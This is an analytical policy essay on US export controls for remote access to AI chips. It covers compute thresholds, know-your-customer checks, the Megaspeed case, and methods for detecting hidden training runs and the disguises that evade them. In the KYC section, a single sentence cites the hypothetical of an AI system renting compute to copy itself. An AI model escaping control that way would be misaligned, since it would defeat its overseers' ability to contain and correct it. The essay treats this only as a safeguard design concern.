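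Constant public traffic can help identify a recommender system in use, but training a recommender is harder to distinguish from training a language model, because both can keep hundreds of chips busy on stored data for weeks. A provider relying on the exception would want, at a minimum, a written statement of use from the customer and a contractual right to check it.

An exception like this saves legitimate businesses a lot of trouble, but dishonest customers can falsely claim any exempt use. A standard could limit the damage by exempting a stated number of chips for a stated service and requiring the customer to report any change. This would add work for the provider, but it would be less of a burden than refusing the customer or investigating all its software.

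### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that were providing covered customers with more than the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from getting new chips.

Comments close only 29 days before the deadline, so operators have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or clarify the counting method. The rule also requires them to have the licence by the end of the 90 days, although they cannot control how quickly BIS decides. An international standard could avoid this problem by letting an existing service continue while an application is pending, but this would also give risky customers more time.

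### Boundaries by country

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil uses a much simpler test based on where the chips are going. It applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers and is far below 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the US lists of countries that raise national security, missile technology and arms embargo concerns.

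American companies are exempt only from the requirement for these five countries, not from § 744.24. An American cloud company can therefore bring 5,000 chips into Malaysia to serve Malaysian customers without a licence, but it needs one if it intends to rent most of them to a company from Shanghai.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This is useful because smugglers can move to a neighbouring country faster than BIS can write a new rule. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. These possible penalties put strong pressure on countries that host data centres to supervise them, but they fall far short of an agreed common standard.

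*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had reportedly paused loans for related projects. These are second-hand accounts from the first weeks, and shipments may recover as BIS issues licences. But the reports suggest that a country test stops a good deal of legitimate trade along with the diversion, at least at first.

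A test based on destination is easy to apply because an exporter always knows where it is sending a shipment, but it has little to do with who uses the chips afterwards. A university in Jakarta needs a licence for the chips, while a similar university in a country that is not on the list may not.

### Counting operations instead of chips

Rules can set a threshold for operations performed instead of chips installed. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 used 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a general-purpose model might pose systemic risks.

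The 2023 order also set a hardware limit, requiring companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 16 bits, that is more than 130 times the § 744.24 threshold. The two limits had different purposes, so the gap does not show that either was wrong. The order was meant to collect information about projects that were very large at the time, while § 744.24 is meant to keep useful amounts of compute from companies that the US government distrusts.

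Three invented rentals show how far the two measures can diverge. The figures assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of theoretical speed.

| Rental | Installed compute | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 B200s for three years | 10.8 million TPP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 B200s for two days | 360 million TPP | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 15,000 B200s for one year | 540 million TPP | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |

The three-year rental stays below 12,000,000 TPP but performs more than twice as many operations as the European threshold. The two-day rental has 30 times the threshold TPP but performs too few operations to reach either the European or the old American threshold. Only the year-long rental of 15,000 chips exceeds all three thresholds.

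A big practical advantage of installed compute is that the provider knows it before the rental begins, because the contract lists the number and type of chips. An operation count is final only when the work is over, and by then the customer may have copied the finished model. The provider can multiply chips by hours to get an upper limit on operations, but the customer may have divided them among several models.

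On the other hand, an operation count is closer to what regulators want to know about a training run, because it includes time. A customer with few chips will still cross the threshold if it trains for long enough. The count is much less informative about running a finished model. Someone using a published model for cyberattacks may do no training, and a threshold on training would miss this. A customer can also avoid most of the training by adapting a published model.

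Both measures become outdated, and operation counts do so in two ways. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so dangerous abilities may appear below a threshold that once seemed safe. Compute also gets cheaper, so more ordinary companies cross the threshold. The same threshold could therefore miss dangerous abilities while covering more companies than the regulator's staff can handle.

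If a threshold is based on installed compute, each new generation of chips reaches it with fewer chips. Reaching 12,000,000 TPP took about 760 H100s and now takes 334 B200s, and it will probably take even fewer future chips. If BIS never changes the threshold, the rule will gradually cover small customers that nobody had in mind in 2026. This matters less for a rule about a few countries than it would for a standard covering every customer in the world, where the cost of checking would rise each year.

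An international standard could reasonably use installed compute to determine which customers a provider must check before signing a contract, and an operation count to determine which projects customers must report. Both thresholds would need a scheduled review, perhaps every year, so that changing them did not require a new agreement among governments.

### Whether remote access is an export

BIS based § 744.24 on the movement of chips partly because of its earlier opinions. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. It likewise did not consider a program exported if a foreign user ran it on an American server without downloading it or receiving any controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a data centre could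 therefore give remote access to customers in countries where sending the chips would have required a licence.

The November rule narrows this position, but remote access is still not an export in itself. BIS relies on its power over chips sent abroad, and on a definition that counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". The Japanese cloud company in the earlier example therefore needs a licence even though its chips stay in their racks.

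The approach is clever but open to challenge. An operator could argue that it is still the user of its own chips and only sells a service, as BIS's earlier opinions seemed to accept. BIS can reply that it has long controlled what people do with American goods abroad, and providing compute to a restricted company is one such use. BIS seems to have the better argument for new shipments, because it can attach conditions before the chips leave. Its case is weaker when a data centre bought its chips years ago and has only changed customers.

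Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". The older rule already required a licence for chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If "for" includes chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some operators may have broken the law in deals they believed were legal. This uncertainty may help explain why lenders and suppliers became so cautious in November.

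The largest gap is in the United States. A chip that an American factory or importer delivers to a data centre in Texas has not gone to a foreign country, so there is no export or in-country transfer for § 744.24 to regulate. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a serious omission for a rule about remote access because most AI compute is in the United States, though American authorities can at least inspect these sites.

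The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS a more direct power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to goods covered by the export regulations, whether or not anyone ships them. Those regulations cover goods inside the United States, so the power could extend to the data centre in Texas. BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and amounts of compute needed a licence.

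Supporters of the bill can point to the old opinions as evidence that BIS needs clearer authority. Latham & Watkins say that a perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the bill pass the House of Representatives. Opponents of § 744.24 can also ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already has. That argument is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes confirms an existing power to prevent lawsuits, and the bill would cover rentals inside the United States that the rule does not cover.

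The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On November 12, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that it or something similar would move forward, partly because Jensen Huang had just left as Nvidia's chief executive. They considered Huang the strongest opponent of chip restrictions. They support some restrictions themselves but worry that badly designed ones would harm American interests. Three weeks later, with Huang back in the debate, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among upcoming laws. Both forecasts come from the same industry newsletter, so they are weak evidence of what the Senate will do.

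## Checking who the customer is

Whether § 744.24 applies to a rental depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider cannot learn this from its machines, and it doesn't know in advance which of its large customers have a Chinese parent, so it has to investigate all of them. KYC checks therefore cover far more companies than the licence requirement does.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed making such checks a legal duty in the United States. The full procedure would have applied to customers whose total computing operations reached the level used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level. The paper suggested a lighter identity check for other cloud customers.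 A January 2021 executive order had already directed the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify and record who opens accounts. The department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024.

### The procedure

Suppose a company in Singapore asks a provider in Malaysia for 1,000 B200 chips for a year, which is three times the § 744.24 threshold. Egan and Heim's list of possible checks, with a few additions, gives the provider eight steps:

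1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For the people who own or control the company, it also collects dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
2. Verify the documents. The provider compares them with government registers in Singapore and in any other country where the owners have companies.
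3. Trace the owners. It follows each large shareholding upwards until it reaches the ultimate parent, and then the people behind that company.
4. Screen the names. It looks for the company, its owners and its directors on restricted-party lists, such as the Entity List and the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations.
5. Ask the purpose. The customer explains in general terms what it will do with the chips, and whether it will rent any of them to others.
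6. Rate the risk. Egan and Heim would look for strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than the most advanced models need.
7. Investigate further if the risk is high. The provider asks for audited accounts, shareholder agreements and proof of where the money comes from, and visits the customer's offices. It reports the customer to the government if the customer fits a high-risk profile that the government has defined.
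8. Repeat the check. The provider does this on a schedule, and also when the customer changes owners, orders more chips or starts using them in an unexpected way.

The first two steps take little extra work, because a company of this size has already given its bank most of the same papers. They also catch little by themselves, because a register shows that a company exists and what it told the registrar, and someone setting up a front company can register it properly. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes an indictment involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company. Prosecutors allege that it never did any real estate business and served to hide shipments of chips to China. A register search would presumably have found a real company. Asking why a real estate company needed advanced processors would have been more useful.

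One unusual reason Egan and Heim give for requiring customers to be legal entities is that an AI system might try to rent compute to copy itself. Proof of incorporation would stop this unless the system found a person or company to sign on its behalf.

Screening depends on the earlier steps, since a provider can look up only the names it has. It also needs the customer's former names and aliases. It needs the parent company's name as well, because a restricted company can set up a subsidiary under a name that isn't on any list.

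Stated purposes are hard to verify, as Heim and Egan conceded in their advice to BIS, but the provider can compare the customer's explanation with its order. Heim and Egan suggest looking at the type of cluster, the connections between the chips and the hours of use, all of which the provider knows without reading the customer's data. If the Singapore company says it will run a chatbot for local shops but wants 1,000 chips with very fast links between them, the provider has a good reason to ask again.

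Some risk factors on Egan and Heim's list are much stronger evidence than others. Unclear funding and an owner based in a country of concern are both strong reasons to look closer. A manager's affiliation with a research institute in such a country is much weaker evidence, because AI research is international and most people with such ties have nothing to hide. Because the list doesn't weight the factors, two providers could rate the same company differently, and the company would choose the more lenient one. A common standard should at least name a few factors that always lead to further investigation.

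### Shares and control

In the invented case, the founders own 40% of the Singapore company and a British holding company owns 60%. A Chinese company owns 60% of the holding company, and British investors own the rest. The Chinese company's indirect stake is:

60% × 60% = 36%

Under a test that multiplies the shares and looks for a stake above 50%, the customer has no Chinese parent, because the Chinese company's stake is only 36%. That figure describes its share of the profits and is a poor guide to its power. Under a test based on control, the customer does have a Chinese parent, because the Chinese company can outvote the other investors in the holding company, and the holding company can outvote the founders. Unless some agreement prevents it, the Chinese company can choose the directors who decide what the chips are for.

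Adding companies to the chain widens the difference between stake and control. With three links of 51% each, the company at the top has a combined stake of only about 13% in the company at the bottom but still controls every company in the chain. The tests can also give different results in the other direction, when an investor has a large stake but no votes.

| The Chinese company's position | Combined share | 25% share test | 50% share test | Control test |
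|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a firm that owns 60% | 36% | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Three links of 51% | 13% | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 40% directly, with the rest spread among small investors | 40% | Caught | Missed | Probably caught |
| 55% directly, in shares without votes | 55% | Caught | Caught | Probably cleared |

Egan and Heim take their definition of an owner from a US Treasury rule that combines the two approaches. A "beneficial owner" is anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls at least 25% of a company, or who exercises substantial control over it. The combination is sensible, but the definition covers only individuals. If five people own the Chinese company equally, each indirectly owns 7.2% of the Singapore company, which is below the 25% threshold. A provider that checked only for individuals could report no large owner and might never record the Chinese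 company's name. Export rules refer to the ultimate parent company, so the provider has to record companies as well as people.

The control test is better for export controls because the aim is to find out who will direct the use of the chips. It is also harder to apply, because voting agreements are usually private and a provider sees them only if the customer shares them. A practical approach would be to treat a majority stake at every link in the ownership chain as control unless the customer proves otherwise, and to ask about voting rights and board appointments whenever a company from a listed country holds 25% or more at any link. The provider in Malaysia would then treat the Singapore company as Chinese-controlled and apply for a licence. The founders could try to rebut this by showing that they appoint most of the directors.

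### When a reseller has the contract

Egan and Heim would have providers investigate the details of "sublessors" where relevant, but they don't divide the work. If the Singapore company rents through a reseller, the reseller has the contract and the best chance of meeting the people behind it, while the provider controls the machines. One workable division is:

| Step | Reseller | Provider running the chips |
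|---|---|---|
| Identify and verify | Collects and checks the user's documents | Checks the reseller in full, and a sample of its user files |
| Trace owners | Finds the user's ultimate parent | Receives the name and headquarters of each large user's parent |
| Screen | Screens before signing | Screens the same names again |
| Ask the purpose | Gets a written statement | Compares it with the order |
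| Rate and investigate | Makes the first rating | Decides on high-risk users |
| Repeat | Reports changes | Adds up each user's chips across all resellers |

The provider's part in the last row matters most because a company can rent 300 B200s from each of two resellers without either reseller knowing about the other rental. If both resellers use the same provider, the provider can add up the chips, but only if both have given it the user's name.

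Resellers may not want to give the provider their customers' names, because the provider could then approach those customers directly. That worry is fair, but a contract could address it by letting only the provider's compliance staff see the files. If there are several resellers in a chain, each contract would have to pass the same duties on to the next company. When a reseller does its part badly, the provider should be responsible, at least for large users, because it can refuse access and the authorities can find it more easily than a small reseller.

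### What US export rules ask for

US export rules already require parts of this procedure, mainly from companies that want to export chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made KYC a condition for case-by-case review of licence applications to sell chips to China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Its application must also describe the buyer's KYC and physical security measures and state that the data centre will limit what it rents out.

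The exporter must also list the remote users that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. For a data centre in China, this probably means almost every customer. The buyer's checks therefore have to pick out prohibited companies, such as certain military users, from among its ordinary customers, rather than turn away Chinese companies in general.

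This arrangement is weak because an American exporter vouches for checks that a Chinese company will carry out after the chips arrive. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by any method it considers appropriate, but its officers would need permission from Chinese authorities to inspect a site. The bureau estimated that 100 more applications would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes each, which is only enough time to fill in the form.

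The January rule also gives some companies a reason to hide their owners. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China can get a case-by-case review. If its subsidiary in Singapore wants the same chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial. Tracing the ultimate parent therefore matters more for a customer in Singapore than for one in Shanghai, whose address already shows its connection to China.

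The headquarters test also covers subsidiaries abroad, so checking only the delivery address is not enough, and a company that avoids looking further can't plead ignorance. The May 31, 2026 guidance that confirmed the test also allowed legitimate data centre operators, until further notice, to keep using and servicing chips they already had. But the November rule has since set a deadline for large rentals to Chinese customers.

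### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case of a customer whose background the authorities came to doubt. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its ownership through Singapore's company records. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 it changed its name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became the company's managing director that month. In November 2023 a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner.

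Liang cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. A *New York Times* investigation, republished in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), found that most of the early shipments came from Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company.

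The official findings on Megaspeed are limited. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. BIS issued guidance on warning signs of diversion the same month. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing does not say any diversion took place, and found no reports of criminal charges. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked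 Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that Singapore's own investigation was still under way.

Megaspeed faces two main allegations. The first is that it smuggled chips into China, which would be illegal. The second is that it sold Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere, which was not necessarily illegal before November. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the second as a suspicion. *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and found no evidence of diversion.

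The most revealing evidence about customers comes from Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed. They show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including transactions with a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. About $300 million of the agreements were between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. But the records connect Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which is one of the companies that BIS listed, to billions of dollars in refundable deposits and to agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

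Tracing Megaspeed's shareholders apparently did not reveal its connection to Alibaba. Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded that a company outside China owned all of it, "with no China shareholders". That may have been correct, but shareholder records would not show an Alibaba subsidiary that provided money and expected computing capacity in return.

A check of registered directors would also have missed Alice Huang's role. Singapore's records show her as managing director only until November 2023, but the two US departments call her the chief executive at the time of the inspection in June 2025. A provider would have had to ask who was actually running the company and compare the answer with the register.

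A supplier that screened customers only against the Entity List would have found nothing under Megaspeed's own name until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. This gap is a good argument for Egan and Heim's proposal that compute providers share information about suspicious customers.

In *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, Liang (2026) found a warning sign that anyone could have checked by visiting the address. But Swiftdata registered the address only in April 2026, after most of the known purchases. A repeat check could have caught the problem, though an odd registered address is weak evidence by itself.

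Asking Megaspeed where its money came from would probably have been the most useful check. In October 2025 the *New York Times* still could not establish where the company had found billions of dollars for chips. If a seller had demanded an answer in 2024, Megaspeed would either have disclosed its dealings with Apex or given the seller a reason to refuse. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found such a connection from outside the company. A large deposit from a future customer can be an innocent way to pay for a data centre, so the connection alone would not have justified turning Megaspeed away. But the seller would have had reason to ask whether the chips were for a company with a Chinese parent, since such a sale already needed a licence. Asking about the money would not have shown whether anyone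 smuggled chips afterwards.

Who makes the decision also matters. A seller gives up revenue when it refuses a customer, and its executives may have personal ties to that customer. A standard could reduce the risk that these interests influence the decision by leaving the final say on large customers to compliance staff whom the sales department and the chief executive cannot overrule.

### What the experience of banks suggests

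Compute KYC copies a system that banks have used for decades. The banks' record is the best available evidence of how compute KYC might work, and it is only partly encouraging.

The system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate covers much more than checking new customers, and it doesn't measure how much money laundering the banks prevented.

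Egan and Heim expect compute KYC to cost far less because it would cover few customers, each paying a lot. That was reasonable for their threshold. A $50,000 investigation would add 0.1% to the cost of a $50 million contract, but 5% to that of a $1 million one. The November rule's threshold is far lower, so providers now have to investigate many customers that Egan and Heim's threshold would have excluded, at a higher cost relative to the value of each contract.

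From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Without inspections and fines, compliance with a compute standard could be just as low at first. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations and having a government team do spot checks, which seems realistic when there are few very large customers.

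Shell companies have remained a problem for banks. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped they would become less useful once a US requirement for companies to report their owners took effect in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States, so the requirement does not help with American shell companies, allegedly including Janford Realtor. Even the original requirement would have done little about Megaspeed, whose owner was listed in Singapore's register all along.

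Another familiar trick is "structuring". American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in one day, so some people split their deposits among accounts or days to avoid a report. A compute customer that knows the threshold can do the same with chips. Unlike divided money, however, chips in separate clusters are much less useful for training one large model. Running finished models is easier to split among clusters.

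False alarms are harder to judge in advance, but an example shows why they matter. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and five of them are hiding a barred parent company. A check that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 3% of the others will produce about 30 false alarms. Staff can investigate the 34 flagged companies by hand. At a bank with a million customers, the same rates would produce about 30,000 false alarms and 4,000 correct ones. Compute providers therefore have an advantage over banks, as long as the threshold stays high enough to keep the numbers small.

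Even a few false alarms can seriously harm the companies wrongly flagged. A provider that can be fined for accepting the wrong customer, but loses nothing by refusing a good one, will tend to refuse doubtful cases. Start-ups with Chinese founders or complicated investors would be hurt most, even honest start-ups. A standard could require the provider to tell the customer what was missing and allow time to supply it.

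### Objections from providers and customers

Companies in the industry disagree about know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Microsoft publicly called for them in 2023, which Egan and Heim take as a sign of goodwill. The call may also reflect Microsoft's size, since a large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a new cloud company can. Egan and Heim also warn that regulators may depend too heavily on the firms they supervise, because those firms know more about the technology.

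Smaller providers could reasonably object to paying to repeat an investigation that a competitor finished a month earlier. Sharing the results would reduce the cost and make it harder for customers to divide their work among providers. American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, though the authorities have said that well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats are unlikely to cause problems. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. It works only if both companies write the names the same way, so shared identification numbers would help.

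Privacy is a more serious concern. Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry to any check that exposed customers' code or data. They reply that KYC needs only ownership papers, billing information and a general statement of purpose. This mostly answers the objection for companies, but the checks also collect home addresses and identity numbers, which would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. A provider could keep the results of its checks and delete copies of personal documents after a fixed period, but investigators would then have less to examine if a check turned out to be wrong.

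Providers also fear losing customers to countries with looser customer checks, and banking offers a possible answer. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded by the G7 in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that its members put into their own laws. It also names countries that fail to apply safeguards and calls for extra checks on their customers. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for compute, with the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort. The comparison is limited because exclusion harms banks, which need to do business with banks in other countries, whereas a data centre that already has its chips can serve customers for years without any other provider's cooperation.

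## Monitoring use, reporting and cutting off access

A customer can pass every identity check and later use the chips it rents for a purpose it never mentioned. To notice this, the provider has to monitor the work without inspecting the customer's code and data, because few companies would rent chips from a provider that did. The provider can learn a fair amount from billing and maintenance records.

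### What usage records reveal

Billing records show chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of rental. A bill for 24,000 chip-hours could mean 1,000 chips for a day or 10 chips for 100 days, so the provider has to check cluster size too. *Governing Through the Cloud* and later work add network and power measurements to these checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three possible signs of a frontier training run: a large number of chips, steady use near their top speed, and particular patterns of communication between them.

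| Signal | Typical of a large training run | Typical of serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip-hours** | Constant for weeks | Rise and fall with demand |
| **Cluster** | One large block with fast links | Many small groups working separately |
| **Traffic between chips** | Heavy and regular across the cluster | Mostly within each small group |
| **Internet traffic** | Low once the data has arrived | Constant, and higher when users are awake |
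| **Power draw** | High, with a dip at each step | Irregular, depending on requests |

No single signal is conclusive. A weather simulation also keeps hundreds of linked chips busy for days, and a company that uses a finished model to summarise its own archive may have almost no internet traffic. Some signals are easier to fake than others. A customer can easily generate extra internet traffic, but it cannot hide from its provider how many chips it is renting.

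### How well software can recognise training

Three studies from 2026 tested whether software can recognise training from such signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory in use, recorded once a second. The study collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, and taught a program to tell training from everything else. The program was right 98.2% of the time.

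The method works partly because training a model takes more energy than running it. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic for the same amount of text, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the weights. A customer can spread this extra work out or mix it with other work, but cannot avoid it.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested their own program against 20 kinds of disguise. Once the program had been given examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It caught fewer of the disguises that were new to it, and its detection rate was lowest, between 43% and 87%, when the designers of those new disguises had studied how an earlier version worked. Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

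These readings are useful only if they are genuine. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own operating system, which can give them control over the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Their program used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

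Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time without prior examples of them. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model's weights change. The rule raised that figure to at least 98%, but they wrote it with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might escape detection more often.

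*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting training with a single meter on the building's power supply, since a probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise found in the study evaded detection over a full day of observation 13% of the time, and in small-scale tests it made training need roughly two to four times as much compute.

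But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data and assumed that one job took 90% of the computing power. That assumption may fit a data centre built for one AI developer, but power data from a building shared by 50 customers would be much harder to interpret. The meter also reacts to any work with a similar rhythm of power use. It seems better suited to a government checking on a data centre's operator than to an operator checking on its customers.

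The two studies on real chips also used at most eight at a time, while § 744.24 becomes relevant at 334 B200s. Larger jobs may well be easier to recognise, as Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest, but somebody should test this on a real cluster before a standard relies on it.

False alarms are another problem. Rahman and Tajdari's program mistook about 3% of non-training work for training. At that rate, a provider that checked each chip every 30 seconds and acted on every alarm would get almost 90 false alarms per chip per day. Averaging over several hours would remove many of the random errors, but a legitimate job that always resembles training would still trigger false alarms.

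The methods also identify workloads less specifically than some rules require. The § 744.24 threshold does not distinguish between training and inference, so a provider can apply it without this software. The exception for recommender systems does depend on the kind of work, but a program that recognises training cannot distinguish training a recommender from training a language model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more out of models by using more compute to run them. The two also overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of a training run is inference. A standard that monitored only training would soon need revision.

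### Estimating the number of operations

A provider can estimate how many operations a customer has performed by multiplying five numbers:

operations = chips × top speed × seconds rented × share of time in use × share of top speed reached

Suppose the Singapore company from the earlier example has been renting its 1,000 B200s for 100 days. Each chip can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The actual total is lower, and the provider has to guess by how much.

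| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of time in use** | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| **Share of top speed reached** | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| **Arithmetic** | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| **Operations** | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

The high estimate is almost five times the low one. Much of the difference arises because the provider may not know whether the customer uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and a B200 is twice as fast with 8-bit ones.

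The range includes the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the provider could not tell whether the customer had crossed it. It could rule out the old American threshold of 10²⁶, because even nonstop 4-bit arithmetic at top speed would give only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A provider can therefore use such an estimate to clear most customers and identify the few that need a closer look.

Better measurements would narrow the range. The usual utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip shows the share of time the chip was doing any work, so it can be 100% while the chip runs far below its top speed. More detailed counters record how busy the matrix arithmetic units are, but not every provider collects this data.

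The provider can also compare its estimate with what the customer says. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or fragment of a word. If the company says it trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

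6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is close to the middle estimate, so the claim is plausible. If the company said the model had only 7 billion weights, the result would be a sixth of the low estimate, and the provider could ask what the chips did for the rest of the time. The company may have a good explanation, since developers use a lot of compute on experiments and failed runs, and a legal threshold for one model may not count all of it.

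### Work divided among providers

Each of these estimates covers only one provider's machines, so a customer that wants to stay below a threshold can split its work among several providers. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements. The customer can run the parts one after another or at the same time.

Running the parts of a split training run at the same time used to be impractical because chips in different places had to exchange results constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A single provider would see modest traffic to an outside address, which is only weak evidence of splitting. The paper concludes that such splitting would be hard to detect unless providers share information.

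Suppose a company with a Chinese parent rents 300 B200s from each of four unrelated providers. Each rental is 90% of the § 744.24 threshold, and together they are 3.6 times it. This may be legal under the November rule, which adds up chips only within one data centre or a group of linked data centres. A standard meant to prevent this would have to count compute across providers and give someone a way to calculate the total.

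The least intrusive remedy is to report regional totals. Each provider would tell a regulator how much compute it had rented in, say, Southeast Asia to companies from each country, without naming them. If many rentals just below the threshold added up to a very large amount, the regulator would know which region and which country's companies to investigate, but not whether the rentals came from one company or twenty.

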